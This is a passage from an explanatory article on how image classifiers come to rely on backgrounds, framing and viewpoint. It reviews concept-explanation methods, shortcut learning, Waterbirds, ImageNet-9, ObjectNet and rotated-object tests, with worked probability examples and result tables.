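CRAFT, a 2023 method by Fel, Picard and colleagues, drops this requirement. It cuts photographs of a class into smaller crops, records the activations for each crop in a matrix A, and approximates A as a product of two smaller matrices:

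A ≈ U W, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of W is a concept, a direction in activation space, and U records how much of each concept every crop contains. Because no entry of U or W can be negative, concepts can only add, so they tend to be parts such as a beak or a patch of grass. CRAFT then varies the amounts of the concepts at random and measures how much of the resulting change in the class's logit is due to each one. It can also repeat the procedure in an earlier layer to break a concept into simpler ones. The LENS website displays such concepts for the ImageNet classes of a ResNet-50, together with generated images. Unlike the components of neural PCA, the concepts only approximate the activations, so their contributions need not add up exactly to the logit.

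### Describing the evidence in words

In neural PCA, a person has to look at the pictures and decide that a component represents, for example, a bird feeder. Newer methods automate this step. DEXTER optimises the wording of prompts for an image generator and passes the generated images to a language model, which describes what they have in common.

Carnemolla and colleagues applied DEXTER to "dog sled", one of the classes for which *Salient ImageNet* had marked all five of the top units as spurious. DEXTER produced a description and pictures for each unit, and none of the five included a sled. In a study, 100 participants compared the generated pictures with heatmaps of what each unit responded to in photographs. They more often saw a similarity in meaning or context when the pictures came from DEXTER, and in shape, colour or texture when they came from the older method DiffExplainer. The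 difference was statistically significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.032).

A second experiment is more informative because the researchers controlled the spurious feature. They trained two classifiers to distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from faces of people aged 50 to 59. One learned from a balanced set, and the other from a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group. For each class, DEXTER generated 50 images that the classifier scored highly. A language model captioned the images, and another instance of the model turned the captions into a report on the classifier's biases.

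Participants rated the reports for accuracy and clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.2 and 4.1 for the two classes of the biased classifier and 3.9 for both classes of the balanced one, so people broadly agreed with the reports. But they already knew about the gender imbalance, and a subtler bias would be a harder test because gender is easy to name.

The reports also closely resembled those the same language model wrote from the real training photographs, with an average similarity of 0.90 out of 1, though some of this similarity probably comes from the shared format. Adding the main cue from a report to the image prompt increased the classifier's activation, which is better evidence that the reports name at least some things the classifier responds to.

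TEXTER, the method from Yamauchi and colleagues, explains one photograph at a time, for any class. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a water snake "stick insect". For that label, TEXTER returned phrases such as "slender antennae", which suggests that the network mistook twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. For the correct class, it returned "slithering through vegetation", so the network had apparently also detected some evidence for the snake.

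These phrases are weaker evidence than they seem because TEXTER chooses them from a list that language models wrote for the classes in question. An explanation for "stick insect" will therefore nearly always describe a stick insect, and it can't mention twigs if the list doesn't include them.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, avoid a fixed list. Their method labels single units, whose weights then link them to classes:

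1. Start with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five of which activate the unit strongly and five of which are random.
2. Ask a language model to propose a new concept based on the scores so far.
3. Generate five pictures of that concept, and add the unit's average activation on them to the scoreboard.
4. Repeat ten times, then ask for one broader concept that summarises the best three.

The concept with the highest score becomes the label. For about a quarter of the units, the label was a concept that the language model had added. One unit started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". If a "dumbbell" class relied on such a unit, you couldn't tell from the class's weights alone whether the evidence was the dumbbell or the person lifting it.

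Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how well a unit's activation separated generated pictures of its label from other pictures. LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.76 to 0.84 for three earlier methods. LINE had an advantage because it used the same image generator as the test, but it still scored higher than the other methods when the researchers gave it a different generator.

The labels did much worse at predicting activations over a whole dataset. A separate vision-language model scored how well each photograph matched a unit's label, and the average correlation between these scores and the unit's activations was only about 0.05. LINE still did slightly better than the earlier methods. The scores are imperfect, but a correlation this low suggests that the labels mostly describe what activates a unit strongly and leave out most of its ordinary behaviour. Both tests are automatic,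 so they don't show whether people would choose the same labels.

The researchers also used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs and leave the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation to almost zero. In other cases the editor failed to remove the object or damaged the picture, so a failed test could mean either a wrong label or a bad edit.

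## Why objects and backgrounds that accompany a category become part of it

How much an arm counts towards "dumbbell" depends partly on how often arms appear in each class, which an invented example can show exactly.

### What the photographs justify

Suppose half the photographs in a set are labeled "dumbbell" and the other half have some other label. A bar is visible in 95% of the dumbbell photographs and 5% of the others, and an arm is visible in 90% of the dumbbell photographs and 10% of the others. Suppose also that the two features are independent within each class, so a dumbbell photograph with a bar is as likely to show an arm as one without a bar.

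The odds of "dumbbell" are its probability divided by the probability of the other label, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. When features are independent in this way, their contributions to the log-odds simply add up. The two classes are equally common, so the sum starts at zero:

- a visible bar adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and a missing bar subtracts the same amount
- a visible arm adds ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197, and a missing arm subtracts the same amount

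For a dumbbell lying on the floor with no arm in view, the log-odds are 2.944 − 2.197 = 0.747, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.747), or about 0.68.

Now suppose only half of the dumbbell photographs show an arm, and the other class stays the same. A missing arm then contributes ln(0.50/0.90) = −0.588. The log-odds for the same picture rise to 2.36 and the probability to about 0.91.

| What the picture shows | Probability of "dumbbell" if 90% of dumbbell photographs show an arm | Probability if 50% do |
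|---|---|---|
| Bar and arm | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bar only | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Arm only | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These are the best possible probabilities given only the two features. They also give the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, so training pushes a classifier towards them. Using the arm to some extent is therefore correct for this set of photographs.

In all four rows, the bar determines the more probable label because it is the stronger evidence, and the arm changes only the confidence. But the arm can decide the label when the bar is hard to see. For example, if a half-hidden bar added only 1.5 to the log-odds, the missing arm would lower the probability of "dumbbell" to 0.33.

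### Features that are easy to extract

The calculation treats the bar and the arm as ready-made inputs. A real network has to learn to detect both from pixels, and one may be much easier to learn than the other.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how this affects what a network learns. They generated 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, so they could control how well each feature predicted the label. They measured how much a network had retained about a feature by training a linear classifier to predict that feature from the network's activations.

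In some of the training sets, shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have learned either or both. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable from an AlexNet, but shape was much less readable, and in some layers it was less readable than before training. When shape and texture were the two perfect predictors, shape was more readable than texture. The order of colour, then shape, then texture was the same in a ResNet-50 and in untrained networks with random weights.

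Another experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input was a list of 32 binary numbers instead of a picture. The first 16 numbers contained a feature that a single layer could extract. The other 16 contained a harder feature that depended on a combination of numbers, none of which was informative by itself. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network still relied more on the easy feature when that one matched only 80% of the time. The best possible classifier would have followed the hard feature whenever the two disagreed, because its log-odds were 2.20, compared with 1.39 for the easy one. The network could learn the hard feature, since it used it when the easy one was a poor predictor.

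Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even stronger preference. They stacked handwritten digits on top of small photographs, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks, including GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, learned to classify the stacks perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the stacks after training didn't change the results, so the networks were using only the digits. Yet GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

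In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the category correctly 95% of the time, while each of many complex features did so every time. Small networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples. When the simple feature was included, the networks used only that feature and reached about 95%, even though the new examples were of the same kind as the training data.

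These tasks are artificial, and Shah and colleagues say only that their conclusions could hold more broadly. A handwritten digit is far simpler than a photographed truck, while a real object and its setting may differ much less in complexity. The experiments show that training can produce a classifier that ignores a good predictor entirely, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

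### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two influences. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it. They compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

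Reliance here measures how closely the network's decisions follow the less predictive feature rather than the more predictive one. A bias of zero means the network uses the less predictive feature exactly as much as the data justify.

Researchers made one feature more available to networks by giving it larger numbers in the input. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear steps such as ReLU.

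They also derived a rule for a simplified two-layer ReLU network, using several approximations. If a_i is the scale of feature i and μ_i is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

a_1 μ_1 > a_2 μ_2

A feature with a predictivity of 0.90 has μ = 1.28, and one with a predictivity of 0.85 has μ = 1.04. The less predictive feature would therefore have more influence if its scale were more than about 24% larger. The exact figure probably doesn't carry over to deep networks, but the calculation shows how a moderate advantage in availability can outweigh a difference in predictivity.

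In photographs, a feature can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues made pictures of a circle and a square in which each shape's colour helped predict the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle when it was four times the size of the square, even when the circle's colour was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects do, which may partly explain why networks use them so much.

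Newer work suggests that predictivity and availability are harder to separate than this account implies. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut matched the true label and found that the shortcut's availability rose with the match. An object or background that often accompanies a category may therefore have more influence both because it is better evidence and because the network learns it more easily. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which used pictures similar to Hermann and Lampinen's, adds learning order and a feature's position to the list of influences.

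### Gradient starvation

An easy feature can keep a network from learning a harder one, because training steps shrink as the network becomes confident and correct. Suppose a network with two classes learns to detect arms first, and arms alone raise the predicted probability of "dumbbell" from 0.5 to 0.9 on most dumbbell photographs. The gap between the prediction and the correct value, 1, shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so each of those photographs changes the network's weight for the dumbbell's bar only a fifth as much as it would have at the start.

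Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this effect gradient starvation. They described it as the most frequent features preventing a network from learning others that are rarer but equally informative. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an exact definition. Write s_i for the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* for the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

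dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

so that making feature i stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature j. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network when two features have unequal strengths and overlap in the training examples.

Its best-known experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it first appears. Networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and the researchers coloured the digits so that colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while one trained on grey digits scored 73.0% in the test. However, the researchers had also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that used only the digit's shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the training labels 80% to 90% of the time, which made it the better predictor in training,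 so starvation isn't needed to explain why the network relied on it.

A test on photographs of celebrities is more convincing. A ResNet-50 learned to tell blond hair from dark hair using 162,770 training faces, of which only 1,387 belonged to blond men. It was right about 95% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on blond men. The researchers then added a penalty that discourages extreme logits, so that easy photographs would keep contributing to training. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83%, and overall accuracy fell to 92%. The training photographs evidently contained enough information to classify most blond men correctly, but ordinary training did not use it. The researchers tuned the penalty's four settings for this task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

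### Animals in unfamiliar places

The most natural way to test a background's influence is to photograph the same kinds of animal somewhere else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or motion. The background stays nearly constant because the camera doesn't move, and no photographer chooses the shot.

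The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 animal classes such as "coyote" and "bird". They trained an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on images from ten of the locations. They then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from nine new locations.

| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
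|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But the mix differed between locations. If coyotes often passed a certain bush, a network could learn to treat the bush as evidence for coyotes, which would help only at that location.

Cropping removed most of the background and cut the errors by more than half, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so backgrounds can't be the whole explanation. The cameras also differed in angle, lighting, and whether they used infrared or a white flash, all of which change how the animal itself looks.

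Recognition in new places remains a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed for shifts between regions and tests it on both these photographs and a set from the African savanna.

### Swapping the background: ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped several hundred ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", and called the result ImageNet-9. They then cut the objects out of the test photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

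Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy by themselves. The researchers therefore compared pasted pictures whose background came from another photograph of the same class with ones whose background came from a random class. The difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's content. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine broad classes.

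| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The gap is 6.0 percentage points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks tested, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. They suspected that more specific classes make a network rely more on the object, since two breeds of dog appear in similar places. But when they trained on 144 classes instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs made no noticeable difference.

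Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% by guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the object, because the patch covering it revealed its size. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on backgrounds with a black rectangle where the object had been.

In the same work, the researchers found a background for 87.5% of the objects that made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, since they searched many backgrounds for one that worked. They also report that the network labelled about 35% of the test photographs correctly in their original form but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those failures are due to the pasting itself, so the figure probably overstates the role of the background.

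More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also made fewer mistakes when the background was misleading. Improvement on ImageNet up to 2020 therefore didn't come mainly from greater reliance on backgrounds.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance (roughly, how unrelated an object is to its surroundings). As a control, it places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to measure how well a network recognises them without a setting that could help or hinder recognition.

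### Waterbirds and the 95% correlation

ImageNet-9 changes the test pictures but doesn't establish how strongly each background was associated with each class in training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set the strength of that association themselves when they built the Waterbirds dataset. Its two classes are waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) and landbirds (all other species). The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water or forest. In training, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

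A ResNet-50 learned to classify every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures, its accuracy averaged 97.3% when weighted to match the training mix, but was only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them.

The network seems to learn the background first. After one pass through the training pictures, average accuracy was 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 6.7%. The background may not be the only reason for this gap. The 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, so there are about 1,100 waterbirds, and landbirds outnumber them by more than three to one. A network can therefore do fairly well early in training by guessing "landbird" more often. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* identifies this majority as a second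 shortcut in the dataset.

A background that matches the label 95% of the time adds 2.94 to the log-odds of that label, the same as the bar in the dumbbell example. Hermann and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with a ResNet-18 and made the bird 99% predictive, which adds 4.60. The best possible classifier would therefore always choose the label that matches the bird, giving it a probability of about 0.84 when the background matched the other label. The network's accuracy on these conflicting pictures fell much more steeply than the best classifier's as the background became more predictive.

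The network classified more of the conflicting pictures correctly when the researchers made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking away its colour. These changes did not affect how well the background matched the labels, which is good evidence that the network relied on it too much because it was easy to use. Waterbirds has since become a standard test for training methods meant to reduce such reliance.

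### Adding noise to objects and backgrounds: RIVAL10

A network might fail on pasted pictures because they look unnatural. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) left the objects in place and added random noise to either the object or its background. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with every object outlined by hand.

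If a_fg is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg its accuracy with noise on the background and ā the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies given their average, which makes it easier to compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise would score 0.20/0.60, or 0.33.

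Networks were on average more sensitive to the object than to the background, but this varied greatly by class. For ships, noise in the background often hurt performance more than noise on the ship, and heatmaps showed networks responding to water and coasts. Moayeri and colleagues report a second class like this, but they identify it as cats in one place and birds in another. For birds, the heatmaps highlighted twigs and branches.

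Adversarially robust ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, much lower than those of ordinary ResNets. This fits the robust ResNet-50's low score on Spurious ImageNet. Vision transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased, while the relative sensitivity of ResNets hardly changed.

A background usually covers more pixels than an object, so the same noise per pixel adds more total noise to the background. The test gave similar results when total noise was equalised between object and background. But heavy noise is unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so the scores are better for comparing networks than for estimating how much a background matters in everyday use.

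### When context is legitimate evidence

A classifier arguably should use context. Boats are usually on water, and ignoring this would waste information. In the dumbbell example, the best possible classifier uses the arm. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removing spurious features can lower accuracy and can harm some groups more than others.

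This objection is right in principle, but it assumes that the frequencies stay the same. The probability of 0.68 for a dumbbell without an arm is correct only where 90% of dumbbell photographs show an arm. In a shop's catalogue, arms might appear in 10% of the pictures whether or not they show dumbbells. The presence or absence of an arm would then provide no evidence, and the correct probability for a picture with a bar would be 0.95. A classifier that still gave 0.68 would be wrong, although it had learned its training photographs perfectly. The camera traps are a real example, since an association between a species and one place is useless elsewhere.

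The objection also doesn't apply when a network relies on the background more than its training photographs justify. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than the best classifier would have, even at the frequencies it was trained on. That excess comes from how networks learn.

*Gradient Starvation* borrows a thought experiment from earlier work in which a network studies a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows, and both give perfect results on the book. Learning to follow the arrows is harmful only if the network fails to learn chess. In the same way, including an arm in the category "dumbbell" matters little if the network also recognises the dumbbell itself well, because a clear view of the object can then outweigh a missing or misleading arm.

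People probably use context too, mainly when the object is unclear. Xiao and colleagues conclude that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs. Their conclusion seems likely, but they didn't test people on the images with swapped backgrounds.

Whether context can justify a label also depends on the label's purpose. Someone searching a photo archive for gyms might find pictures useful even if the dumbbells are just out of view. ImageNet's workers, however, confirmed that the object itself was in the picture. By that standard, context can support a guess about a half-hidden object, but "hummingbird" is still the wrong label for a feeder with no bird.

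## How framing and viewpoint in the photographs shape the category

Photographers decide how much of the background a picture shows, which partly determines how much the background influences the classifier. They also decide where in the frame the object sits and which side of it faces the camera. Many make the same choices, so a training set can contain hundreds of photographs of chairs but hardly any taken from below.

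### Size and position in ImageNet

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured how ImageNet's photographers frame objects, using boxes that annotators had drawn around the labelled objects. They gave each class a centre score C and a size score S:

C = mean of 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|)

S = mean of (h × w) / (H × W)

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the picture's centre to the box's centre, as fractions of the picture's width and height. The box measures h by w, and the picture measures H by W. If the box's centre is a tenth of the picture's width to the right of the picture's centre and a fifth of the picture's height below it, the centre score is 0.8.

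Most classes have high centre scores, and the size scores average about 0.5, so a typical box fills about half the picture. Russakovsky and colleagues report a lower figure, 35.8%, possibly because they count every object separately and pictures with many objects tend to show small ones. "Toyshop" has the highest score on both measures, while "volleyball" has the lowest centre score and "balance beam" has the lowest size score.

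Fatima and colleagues then removed the objects, filled the holes with a program that generates plausible background, and classified the edited images with a ConvNeXt. The network was more often still correct for classes whose objects were usually small and off-centre. The correlation was weak, but "volleyball", "canoe" and "snorkel" were among the classes it recognised best without the object.

Framing may shape the category partly because a convolutional network averages its last maps over all positions, giving each one equal weight. An object that fills half the picture covers about 25 of the 49 positions, while one that fills a sixteenth covers about three, leaving about 46 that respond mostly to the surroundings.

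### Random crops make objects look larger

Cropping changes the photographer's framing before a network processes the photograph. In training, a standard procedure cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph, and 54% on average, as *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) calculates. In testing, the usual procedure cuts out a fixed central square, which covers about 77% of a square photograph.

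Stretching a small rectangle to the full 224 pixels enlarges the object in it. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out by how much. If σ² is the rectangle's share of a square photograph, then

size in testing / size in training = σ × K_image / K_train

The side of the training crop, K_train, is 224 pixels. The test procedure scales the photograph to a side of K_image, usually 256 pixels, and then cuts out the central square. If a training rectangle covers a quarter of the photograph's area, σ is 0.5, and the object looks 0.57 times as large in testing as in training. The average ratio over all the rectangles is about 0.80.

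This matters because a convolutional network has no built-in way to handle changes in an object's size. A filter that detects a small wheel can detect it almost anywhere in the picture, but the network has to learn separately what a large wheel looks like.

Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops on larger ones. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, where objects look 29% larger, and then fell to 76.6% at 448. Larger crops also contain more detail, which could explain some of the gain. But for tests at 224 pixels, training at 160 pixels worked better than training at 224, even though the training images contained less detail, which is better evidence that the size of objects in training matters in itself.

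Random crops can also miss the object altogether. The label stays the same, so training on such a crop strengthens the link between the class and its surroundings. Cropping also affects how much networks rely on texture.

### Moving and shrinking the object

To separate size, position and background, Fatima and colleagues built a test set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet:

1. Cut out the contents of the object's box and fill the hole.
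2. Resize the cut-out to a square of 56, 84 or 112 pixels.
3. Paste it in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-pixel background, which is either the object's own filled-in background or a random one.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on ordinary test photographs.

| Side of the object's box | Share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
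|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 1/16 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 84 pixels | 9/64 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 112 pixels | 1/4 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

A random background lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points when the object was small and by 19 when it was large. Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. For this network, size mattered far more than position, and it mattered most when the background was misleading.

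The effect of the background is probably somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Objects that annotators missed stayed in the background. A missed object helps the network find the right label when the main object is on its own background, but shows a different class when the background is random. The pasted square also has visible edges and often a distorted shape.

Small objects also lose detail, but this is a lesser problem. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a second ResNet-50 on equal numbers of all twelve kinds of picture. Its accuracy on small central objects with random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%, and the accuracy gap between own and random backgrounds shrank from 34 points to 8. The small squares evidently contain enough information to identify many of the objects, but the network had not learned to use it from ordinary photographs. Part of the gain may come from learning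 to look for a pasted square, which wouldn't help with small objects in real photographs.

Better results on ordinary photographs didn't always carry over to objects in unusual positions. A heavier training recipe, which blends pictures together and erases parts of them, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs to 80.3%. But its accuracy on large objects in the corner of a random background fell from 46.6% to 36.4%.

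Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, report a much larger effect of position. They shifted 100 ImageNet photographs until the object touched the edge, wrapping whatever left the picture on one side around to the other. A ResNet-50 that normally scored 72.1% got only 5% of these right. A ResNet-50 trained on randomly shifted photographs scored 61% on the edge-shifted photographs and 66.8% on ordinary ones.

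That collapse is hard to reconcile with the small effect in the corner test. The wrap-around shift creates a seam in the picture, but Szabó and Horváth point out that smaller shifts also create one and hardly changed the predictions. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only 100 photographs from ten classes.

In a better-controlled experiment, Szabó and Horváth pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs and trained networks to outline and classify them. When networks were trained with digits only near the centre, moving the digits to the edges increased the loss about 16,000 times. When networks were trained with digits at the edges and tested with them at the centre, the loss only about doubled. Szabó and Horváth suspect the cause is the border of zeros that convolutional networks add around the picture, which affects units near the edge. Training only on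 central objects doesn't teach a network to handle this effect.

### What 324 crops can and cannot show

If framing matters this much, a network might label two crops of the same photograph differently. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried 324 crops of every ImageNet test photograph. They scaled each photograph to 36 sizes and, at each size, cut a 224-pixel square around each of nine points. They counted a photograph as correct if the network labeled at least one of its crops correctly.

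| Network | One standard crop | Best of 36 selected crops | Best of 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.8% | 95.1% | 97.2% |

When the researchers also counted labels from a later relabelling of ImageNet as correct, the vision transformer reached 98.91%. They suggest that classifiers since AlexNet may have improved largely by learning to zoom in on the right part of the picture, rather than by describing that part better.

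The results don't establish this. The 90% for AlexNet is an upper bound, because picking the successful crop requires already knowing the right label. Trying many crops also makes a correct guess by chance much more likely. With 324 different guesses among 1,000 classes, a network guessing at random would include the right one 32.4% of the time.

Chance can raise the score even more when a network partly recognizes the object. Suppose a network can identify a dog but mostly guesses the breed, so that it labels one crop in ten correctly. If its errors on different crops were independent, the chance of at least one correct label in 36 crops would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%. Real crops overlap, so the errors are correlated and the true figure would be lower. Even so, a network can score high without finding the right region.

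Taesiri and colleagues cite the 36-crop results, where random guessing gives only 3.6%, as evidence that luck is not the explanation. But they had selected those 36 crops because they produced correct labels on the same photographs, and the dog example shows that 36 attempts can be enough to get a correct label by chance.

They also tested a kind of zooming that doesn't need the labels, which adjusts the network for each test photograph until its predictions on 16 random crops become confident and consistent. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, a small part of the 21-point gain in the table. Networks may still zoom in some sense, but showing that would require evidence from how they process a whole picture.

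The researchers then searched ImageNet and related test sets for pictures that a version of CLIP had mislabelled in all 324 crops. The resulting test set, ImageNet-Hard, has 10,980 pictures, including sketches and objects in unusual poses. The best network they tested, an EfficientNet-L2 that takes 800-pixel images, labelled 39.0% of them correctly, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. The researchers estimate that about 15% of the labels are unreliable, so a perfect score isn't realistic. But in many of its errors the network confused things as different as a llama and a plectrum, which better framing alone would probably not fix.

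### ObjectNet and the dispute over its cause

Zooming can't show a side of the object that the camera didn't capture. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test set that shows objects from less typical sides. Workers photographed objects in their own homes, following random instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

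Networks from AlexNet to the best of 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints they had randomised in ObjectNet.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that networks might fail on ObjectNet because of clutter rather than odd angles, since its photographs also contain other objects, while ImageNet pictures usually show one main object. Borji drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 photographs from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and ran networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji got for whole photographs with the same code. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

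Taesiri and colleagues' results with crops support part of this objection. The success rate on ObjectNet differed by up to 23 points depending on which part of the photograph the crops came from, and it was highest for crops from the centre, while the differences on ImageNet were small. Zooming in on the centre removes much of the clutter around an ObjectNet object.

Accuracy remained far below its ImageNet level even with the photographs cropped to Borji's boxes, so clutter explains only part of the drop. The rest combines the effects of rotation, viewpoint and unusual surroundings, and people also find the objects in some of the photographs hard to recognize.

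Training data made a large difference. Taesiri and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a CLIP model trained on a very large set of captioned internet pictures were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (75.8% and 75.0%). On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 scored 36.2% and CLIP 66.3%.

### Turning three-dimensional models

With computer-generated pictures, a researcher can turn an object and change nothing else, which separates the effect of viewpoint from other causes. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated 3D models of 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a rocking chair, and tested 38 networks on 27,540 pictures. Accuracy on these pictures averaged 29.5 percentage points lower than on pictures of the same objects within 10 degrees of upright. The networks did worst at about 90 degrees, where even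 the best one mistook a tank for a shield.

An EfficientNet trained on 300 million pictures lost only 14.5 points. Very large training sets helped more than any particular network design. The best networks also did better when the object had a plain background, probably because an upright scene around a tilted object misled them.

When an object was both rotated and resized, a network's chance of recognising it was roughly the product of its chances for each change alone. For example, a network that recognised 80% of rotated objects and 90% of resized ones would recognise about 72% of objects with both changes.

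Everyday photographs seem easier to classify than images of 3D models. Abbas and Deny also tested frames from videos people filmed while walking around real objects. Accuracy on these frames was only 5.2 points lower on average than on a set of mostly typical views, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. People walking around a chair rarely film it from below, so the results for 3D models mainly concern views that people seldom photograph.

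Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. Each picture showed one object without a background, and both groups chose between two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who took the test | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
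| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

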